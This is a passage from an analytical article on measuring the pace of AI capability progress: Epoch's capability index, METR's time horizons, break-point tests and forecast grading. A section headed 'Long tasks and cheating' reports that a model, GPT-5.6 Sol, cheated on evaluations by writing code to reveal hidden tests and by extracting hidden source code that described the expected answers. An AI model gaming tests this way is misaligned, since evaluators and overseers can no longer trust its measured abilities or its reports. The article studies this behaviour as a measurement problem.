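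Extreme scores remain a problem in the Bayesian version because its formula for chance variation can't accept scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. The formula uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, so raising the replacement value by 0.09 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99.99%, changes the logarithm from −6.9 to −9.2. Repeating the fit with several replacement values, or leaving out perfect scores, would show how much each model's ECI depends on this choice.

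The scale also depends on which subjects the benchmarks cover. The researchers say their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning, so "general" capability gives those skills more influence than their role in everyday work would justify. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Analysts can choose other benchmarks or change their weights, as long as enough models have been tested on them.

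Adding missing subjects to the index improves its coverage but makes comparisons over time harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July 2026 that seven newly tracked benchmarks had joined the index. If difficult coding tests are added, models that are strong at coding may rise relative to others, because coding then counts for more at the top of the scale. For coding, browsing, computer use and paid work, the natural check is to refit the scale with each kind of work weighted equally, then again leaving out one kind at a time.

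### Four capabilities instead of one

A four-axis version of the ECI from late summer 2026 gives each model a separate ability on four skills. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which say how much each skill counts towards its score. With θ₁ to θ₄ as the model's abilities and d as the difficulty, the basic formula becomes

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

with an adjustment for tests on which guessing earns some credit. A strong skill can make up for a weak one, because the formula adds them together.

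The extra axes are partly meant to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single capability score can't rank people above these models on one benchmark and below them on the other. The data therefore include nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

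The names of the axes come from the benchmarks that depend most on each one:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and chemistry and biology tests |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro and GBAEval |
| Legacy question-answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

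The agentic axis matters for a common ranking because it combines freelance projects with software repair. No separate axis appeared for paid work, browsing or desktop use. This fits Zhu's finding that four work benchmarks did not form their own factor, although both results depend on which benchmarks had enough scores.

The data are too sparse to determine the axes on their own. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated fits produced the same axes only with two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that a new release in a model family probably improves on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human tiers and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

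The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit better than the one-axis version did, by about 1,000 points on the measure used for the comparison, with an uncertainty of 33. The two assumptions accounted for a much smaller gain of about 107, with an uncertainty of 18. But the comparison included human test-takers and puzzles that are easy for people, on which a single axis was bound to do badly, so it doesn't show how much four axes improve predictions among AI models alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who predicted only models' scores, got the best results with two components.

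Separate axes don't provide a common unit of growth either, because each has its own arbitrary scale and the assumption that new releases improve pushes scores upwards on all of them. An analyst can partly get round this by comparing the dates at which models pass the same human tier on different axes. The main set of fits puts the best models level with skilled generalists on the agentic axis in about summer 2026 and projects that they will pass committees of experts by mid-2027. However, the human results on that axis come from only a handful of measurements, and the alternative fits move the forecast dates by months to years.

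## Using human working time as the common scale

The best-known measure of task difficulty that doesn't depend on models' scores is how long the task takes people. If a spreadsheet task takes two minutes and a software repair takes two hours, the repair is 60 times as long, or about six doublings, and an analyst can calculate this before any model attempts either task. The approach works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is much more true of some kinds of work than others.

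### How the time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. For a task that takes people a time t,

success probability = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the number of logits the model loses each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. For a model with a horizon of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

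| Human time | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 8% |

The slope also determines how much the horizon shrinks at a higher success rate. The 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β), which is 12 minutes in the first column and 27 in the second. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, notes that the best model's horizon in METR's early data was about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.7. Extending the same curve to 99% would put the horizon below one minute. METR says it can't measure the 99% horizon because that would take around 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

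To measure a horizon, METR times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits the curve. The human times are approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has about four human attempts at a typical task, and that it uses an expert's figure for the 29% of its 228 tasks that have no valid timings. Such errors affect the level of a horizon more than its growth. If every human time in a field is twice the true value, every horizon in that field will be too, but the doubling time will still be correct.

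The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split among many workers, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems therefore doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task.

The curve can't show how likely a model is to fail in each further minute of work, because it compares different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the curve mixes changes in the risk of failure during a task with differences between tasks. Those differences are large. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

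A simple model explains how horizons can grow exponentially while accuracy improves only slightly. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε, and any error ruins the task. The task length at which it succeeds half of the time is about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises that length from 69 steps to 138. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this argument to describe the horizon as an unbounded transformation of an error rate that can't fall below zero. Real steps aren't independent, and agents can correct mistakes, but the model shows how horizons in two fields can grow at the same rate if their error rates fall by the same proportion, even if one field has a much higher error rate.

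### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the method to nine benchmarks outside METR's own task suite, including maths contests, science questions, desktop use, self-driving and questions about videos. Where the published data gave results for tasks of different lengths, METR could fit the curve much as it had for software. For some benchmarks, it had only an overall score and some information about how long the tasks took people.

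In that case, the analyst assumes a slope and looks for the horizon that would produce the observed score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 4 and 16 minutes, β is 0.6, and a model scores 62%:

1. Try a horizon of 4 minutes. The formula predicts success rates of 77%, 50% and 23%, an average of 50%, which is too low.
2. Try 8 minutes. The predictions are 86%, 65% and 35%, an average of 62%, so the estimated horizon is 8 minutes.

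In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software and reasoning tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. A software horizon of 100 minutes would correspond to 1 to 2.5 minutes of computer use. METR attributes the gap partly to models' poor perception of what is on the screen.

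These results would support a common pace even though the levels are far apart. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use stays 21 to 27 months behind software. But if computer-use horizons double every eight months while software horizons double every four, a 64-fold gap will grow to 512-fold in two years.

Before METR published the comparison, Thomas Kwa, who worked on it, predicted in the comments on Ho's essay that other benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement on benchmarks closer to economic output. The OSWorld and WebArena results match Kwa's prediction, but the much slower growth in self-driving does not.

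The length of a horizon in one field is very weak evidence of ability in other fields. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that computers of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days in chess. The estimate relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but nobody would have inferred from how those computers played chess that they could do a day's office work.

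In January 2026, METR repeated the 40-to-100-fold figure from the 2025 comparison. Extending the OSWorld line with newer scores is risky because of the benchmark's July 2025 repair. The growth rate also depends heavily on a number that METR had to assume.

### How the slope changes the growth rate

If every task in a benchmark takes people the same time, the number of doublings between two scores is

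gain in logits / β

Suppose every task takes two minutes, and the best score rises from 40% to 80% in a year, a gain of 1.79 logits.

| Assumed β | Horizon at 40% | Horizon at 80% | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 minutes | 9.9 minutes | 3.0 | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 1.6 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 1.5 | 8 months |

The scores are the same in both rows, and adding more two-minute tasks would not show which row is right. METR had to assume a value of β for OSWorld, whose tasks are mostly short, so its estimate of OSWorld's growth rate is uncertain. Taking β from software tasks would mean assuming that difficulty rises with length in the same way for desktop work, which is part of what the comparison is supposed to test.

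The choice of β matters much less when tasks differ widely in length. If tasks are spread evenly over 12 doublings, from one minute to about 68 hours, a rise in score from 40% to 60% equals about 2.5 doublings with a β of 0.6 and 2.4 with a β of 1.2. If every task has the same length, the same rise equals 1.4 doublings with a β of 0.6 and 0.7 with a β of 1.2. A desktop benchmark for measuring pace should therefore include tasks of one minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day, and publish the results for each length.

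OSWorld 2.0, with its much longer tasks, makes a rough check possible. The current agents score around 80% on the original OSWorld, with its typical task of about two minutes. On the new benchmark's tasks of under 45 minutes, *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24%. If those tasks average 30 minutes and the agents complete 22% of them, the two benchmarks imply these horizons:

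| Assumed β | Horizon from the original OSWorld | Horizon from OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.9 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 0.68 | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| 1.2 | 4.5 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

The estimates agree on a horizon of about eight minutes when β is about 0.68, close to the slope in METR's early software data. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives METR's software estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, nearly 90 times as long. That would put the 2026 gap within the range METR found in 2025.

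This agreement is only weak evidence of equal growth. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the gap could be from about 37-fold to 480-fold. The two desktop benchmarks also differ in more than task length. The original used newcomers' times, while the new one uses skilled users' times and stricter scoring. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that agents often fail at tasks people find easy.

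Some researchers try to avoid collecting human times altogether. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers how long tasks would take people from how models perform on them. It puts the horizon of frontier models at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%, with the 80% horizon doubling roughly every seven months. Inferred times make it much easier to cover more benchmarks, but they are less useful for comparing how fast models improve in different fields, because the estimated difficulty comes from the models' scores.

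### When human time is a poor measure of difficulty

The horizon requires a reliably positive β, which video understanding tasks don't have. METR used video length to estimate human time for these tasks and found that it predicted success poorly. This is probably because a question about an hour-long film may concern only one scene. A person has to watch until that scene appears, but a model can receive frames from the whole film at once.

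The horizon becomes meaningless as β approaches zero. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly for videos of every length from one minute to one hour, its success doesn't fall to 50% at any length in the data. With a fitted β of 0.01, the formula would place the horizon 110 doublings above the length of a typical video.

The fees in SWE-Lancer don't work as a measure of difficulty either. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though jobs that take an engineer longer should generally pay more. METR says it doesn't know why. Fees may partly reflect urgency or a client's budget. An agent that earns twice as much on SWE-Lancer therefore hasn't necessarily doubled the length of the jobs it can do.

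METR has since proposed another way to use money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. The horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent would have to spend the same amount to achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The estimated horizons for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. This method doesn't rely on a task's price predicting whether a model will succeed. But the results so far come from one project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

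#### A flat curve for paid work

The most extensive evidence on paid work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models answer examples of more than 6,000 occupational tasks that are at least partly text-based, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

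Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling. In about half of the occupational groups, including legal work, the relationship between human time and success was indistinguishable from zero. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's software data, a tenfold increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08, or about 0.33 per doubling. This is four times as steep, but still flatter than the 0.7 per doubling implied by METR's own curves, probably because the fit pools models of very different ability.

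Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the times would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks have more definite answers. Every prompt in their survey included the information needed for the task, and the models were told to write at most 700 words, so the result may not apply to agents that handle files and programs over many hours.

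With such a flat curve, even modest progress produces a very short doubling time. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of frontier models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 logits:

| Slope | Logits per doubling | Doublings in 15 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid text tasks | 0.08 | 5.4 | 2.8 months |
| METR's software tasks, same method | 0.33 | 1.4 | 11 months |

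Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months from their full data, but the same ten-point gain would give 11 months on the steeper curve. The 2.7-month figure therefore doesn't establish that paid work is improving at least as fast as software, or that the commenter who expected slower progress was wrong. Mertens and colleagues recommend following success rates instead, and estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. That measure is easier to interpret, but comparing it across fields is still difficult because the benchmarks' tasks differ.

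### Doublings that are not equally hard

Even on METR's software tasks, where human time predicts difficulty well overall, some doublings of the time horizon are much easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, replacing log₂t in the formula with a curve that could bend. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

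Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures they used. Estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The long-run trend changed little. When they plotted the models' underlying abilities instead of their horizons and adjusted the units, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

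The flat stretch can distort comparisons between fields with different horizons. Software horizons had passed 30 minutes by mid-2025, while computer-use horizons were only a few minutes. If desktop tasks have a similar flat stretch, computer-use horizons could double unusually quickly while crossing it, and the gap with software would seem to close without any extra improvement in ability. Desktop tasks may not follow the software curve, so an analyst needs to plot human time against difficulty separately for each field.

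### Long tasks and cheating

Horizon estimates became much less precise in 2026 because the best models could solve many of METR's longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

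To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. With too few failures, the data do little to constrain the fitted curve for long tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the record set by a model released two months earlier, but the lower limit of the estimate was 5 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

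How METR treats cheating can matter even more. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

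| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. This may underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

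The range from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the choice of scoring rule alone would shift the model's estimate by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. If cheating becomes more common from one model to the next, counting it as failure would make growth look too slow, and counting it as success would make growth look too fast. A comparison between fields needs the same scoring rule in each and a check that cheating is about equally easy to detect.

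METR has started to use other evidence alongside the suite. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a limited-budget version of the contest to speed up the training of a language model. Its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

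Longer tasks should make it possible to measure the strongest models again, but they can also bend the trend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time at the same rate for tasks longer than those in the older suite. If the new tasks take people several times as long but are only slightly harder, time horizons will jump as models reach them, even if ability keeps growing at the same pace.

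## Telling a change of pace from chance

Developers release frontier models at irregular intervals and every capability measurement has some error, so a series can seem to speed up or stall while the underlying pace stays the same. An analyst needs to know how precisely the data determine a growth rate before asking whether it has changed.

### A growth rate and its interval

The usual estimate is the slope of a straight line through the models that set records, with release date on one axis and capability on the other. For models with dates tᵢ and capabilities yᵢ, least squares gives

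slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

standard error of the slope = s/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t̄ and ȳ are averages, and s is the typical distance of the points from the line. A longer period makes the slope estimate more precise because it adds models and spreads their dates further apart. Suppose s is 2 ECI points. Six models spread evenly over one year give a 95% interval of about ±6.6 points a year around the slope, and eleven models over two years give about ±2.2. With only one year of records, we therefore can't distinguish growth of 8 points a year from 14.

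For time horizons, the analyst fits the line to the logarithm of the horizon. A slope of g doublings a year means a doubling time of 365/g days.

These formulas assume that the errors are independent, but record-setting models share benchmarks, and each has to beat the one before. Many analysts therefore use a bootstrap. They draw models at random, allowing repeats, rebuild the sequence of records, and refit the slope. They do this thousands of times to see how much the slope varies. METR resamples tasks and runs instead, which measures how much the result depends on the particular tasks. A claim about the pace of progress in general has to allow for both kinds of variation.

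### How the starting date changes the rate

METR published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon in January 2026:

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (older task suite) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given | 17-fold |

All three rows include the models of 2024 and 2025, so they do not independently confirm a speed-up. Suppose the newest model's measured horizon is twice its true value, which is about the largest error usually within METR's intervals. In a two-year fit with eight evenly spaced models, that error would add 0.29 doublings a year to the estimated growth. In a seven-year fit with 14 models, it would add 0.05. The error would shorten every doubling time in the table, with the largest effect on the fit covering the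 shortest period.

The periods also start at different points in the trend. On METR's older task suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had one of only 6.6 minutes in April 2024. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this plateau and keeps the climb that followed. Such a fit is a fair description of recent growth, but an analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest slope has partly chosen the result. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first suggestion of a faster pace in 2024 rested on just six data points.

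Changing the tasks can change the estimated doubling time almost as much as changing the period. For models since 2023, METR's older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 on the new one. The new suite lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new estimate lies within the old one's uncertainty interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

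Errors in the human times could also create a false acceleration. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Between February and November 2025, the best Claude model's horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. As an illustration, if wrong estimates for long tasks had doubled the November figure, the true rise would be from 60 to 160 minutes, doubling every 193 days, about the same as the rate since 2019. METR accepts that mistimed long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, but expects little effect on the long-run trend because its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest.

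### Testing for a break

The simplest test for a change of pace fits two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c afterwards. The analyst tries many dates, keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS), and compares the result with a single line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. One common measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is

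AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

for n points and k parameters, and a lower value is better.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this test to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, a ratio of 1.85. The two-line fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the single line, which favours two lines by a factor of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5.

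That factor is probably too high. With only 17 points, the standard small-sample correction to the AIC reduces it to about 4. Epoch AI also searched 5,000 candidate dates for the break, which gives the two lines more freedom to fit the data than one extra parameter accounts for. Its bootstrap gives 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. Growth probably did speed up, but the test gives only a rough idea of when and by how much.

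The first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, just after that interval for the break date ends. Two joined lines can date a break too early if progress included a sudden jump, because they cannot represent a jump. Suppose growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year and scores also jumped by 5 points when reasoning models arrived. The later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one 5/(15 − 8) years, or about eight and a half months, before the jump. If the jump came in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the apparent break would fall around the start of April 2024.

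A later comparison supports this reading. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted the performance of models from the next six months. On the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of maths questions, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't show whether the change was sudden.

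Models without reasoning seem to have continued at roughly the old pace. In Epoch AI's table of the ECI frontier, the best score among them rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. Nine months is a short period, but that rate is much closer to 8.3 than to 15.5.

The fourth series in the April comparison, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that desktop use or paid work sped up in 2024 because maths and programming did.

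### How often the alarm is false

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, ran a similar test on its own scale. It found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio was 1.95, just below the 2 that the researchers required to declare an acceleration. This near miss is poor evidence against a doubling, since an unbiased estimate of a true doubling would fall below 2 about half the time. The result also adds little to Epoch AI's ratio of 1.85, because the two tests use largely the same benchmark scores.

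The paper also tried the test on simulated data, where the date of the change was known. The researchers generated artificial models and benchmarks, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the growth rate of capability from a chosen date. With moderate noise, the test detected the change within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was four times the baseline level as when it was half the baseline. It was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

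In artificial data with no acceleration, the test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

What an alarm means depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose a real one is under way in 10% of the periods an analyst examines, and the test detects 90% of them. Both numbers are assumptions. In 1,000 periods, the alarms would be:

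| False-alarm rate | Real accelerations detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 90 | 126 | 42% |
| 38% | 90 | 342 | 21% |
| 54% | 90 | 486 | 16% |

At the average rate, an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than real. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 2%.

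Testing several families of benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an analyst tests coding, browsing, desktop use and paid work separately, and each test has a 38% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed is 85%. With a 14% rate, it is still 45%. "Desktop use has accelerated" is therefore a weak finding if the analyst tested four families and reported the one that stood out.

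### What a second measure adds

Under the same assumptions, two fully independent alarms would raise the probability of a real acceleration to 38%, and three to 60%. If the second test repeats the errors of the first, its alarm adds little evidence, and the probability stays near 21%.

METR's horizons and the ECI are only partly independent. They use different tasks and scoring, but they measure many of the same models, and both rely heavily on tasks that a script can check. Capability on the paper's scale predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration in both measures could come from a shared flaw in measurement, since designers build benchmarks in response to current models. The two measures also agree only loosely on the acceleration. Epoch AI found a speed-up of 40% in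 METR's data from October 2024, compared with 85% to 90% in the ECI from April 2024.

Evidence from outside benchmarks has different errors, but it can mislead too. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies excluding Gemini grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That looks like acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. An invented example shows the effect:

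| Year | Company A (3-fold growth) | Company B (10-fold growth) | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7-fold |

A line of benchmark records can steepen even when no developer speeds up, if one whose models have long been improving faster takes the lead. It is therefore worth fitting a separate trend to each developer's models.

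### The index through late 2026

Epoch AI fitted its post-2024 slope to data that ended in December 2025, so later models are a fair test of it. The table starts each projection from GPT-5. The last column applies a further speed-up of 1.9 times from October 2025.

| Record | ECI | At 8.3 a year | At 15.5 a year | With a further 1.9-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
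| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154 | 152 | 154 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 166 | 159 | 167 | 179 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 174 (new method) | 161 | 170 | 185 |

Astra came within a point of the 15.5-point line. Fable 5.2 is four points above it, but Epoch AI changed its method in November, which raised Astra's score from 166 to 169. If the change raised Fable 5.2's score by a similar amount, Fable 5.2 is also close to the line. The faster pace that began in 2024 has therefore continued, and the best released models show no sign that it has doubled again.

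The 1.9 comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

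This result and the steady public frontier can both be right, because a developer that moves from behind the frontier to the front must improve faster than the frontier does. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was four points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, and a year later Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of Astra. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.7 without the newest of these. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that a reader looking only at the public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model.

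METR had unusually good access, including about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But Infobae also lists METR's own reservations. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. The investigation is good evidence that one company's models have improved faster on checkable tasks, but it doesn't show faster progress in desktop use or paid work.

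### Forecasts made beforehand

A forecast is a stricter test than a fitted trend, because nobody can adjust the starting date, the curve or the choice of benchmarks to fit the results. For example, METR reported in March 2025 that horizons were doubling every seven months. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 gives about 146 minutes for November, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes.

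One way to grade such a forecast is to divide actual progress by predicted progress. The ratio is 2.4/1.3, or about 1.9, in doublings and 260/86, or 3.0, in minutes, so the forecaster also needs to fix the scale in advance. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone, 170 to 729 minutes, allows a ratio from 1.2 to 2.8 in doublings. Horizons probably grew faster than forecast, but by an uncertain margin.

The ratio is harder to interpret across several benchmarks. In this invented example, a forecaster makes a prediction one year ahead for each of three:

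| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Actual | Progress divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 50% | 80% | 70% | 0.67 |
| Desktop use | 30% | 50% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Web research | 20% | 25% | 40% | 4.0 |

Two of the three benchmarks fell short of the forecast, so the median ratio, 0.75, describes the set better than the average, 1.8, which suggests that progress was far ahead of schedule. Software repair and web research both gained 20 points, and their ratios differ only because the forecaster expected less from web research. The ratios show where the forecaster was too optimistic or too cautious. They would show which kind of work improved faster only if the forecasts had assumed equal progress in comparable units.

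A ratio of 0.67 doesn't mean that later milestones will take 1.5 times as long. If the forecast was for accelerating growth, with gains proportional to the square of time, two-thirds of the first year's gain should have arrived after √0.67, or about 0.82, years, so the benchmark would be only about ten weeks behind.

Discussion of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how much a verdict depends on the exact forecast. On *tdko's shortform*, one of the forecasters behind the scenario's timelines model agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, but argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the central path of the original model, and that critics were using a simplified version of that path. A participant pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of o3 on olympiad maths but behind it on SWE-bench and METR's tasks.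 A result in one field is therefore a poor test of a forecast about all of them.

By November 2026, thezvi was describing METR's findings about Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The earlier verdict was about general progress up to GPT-5, while this one was about how much AI was speeding up research at one company. A forecast can be too fast on one item and too slow on another, so a grader should publish the predicted and actual values for every item along with any overall ratio.

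### A checklist for one family of benchmarks

Growth rates in different families may be in different units, so the figure to compare is each family's ratio of later to earlier growth. A claim that one family has sped up or fallen behind should pass these checks:

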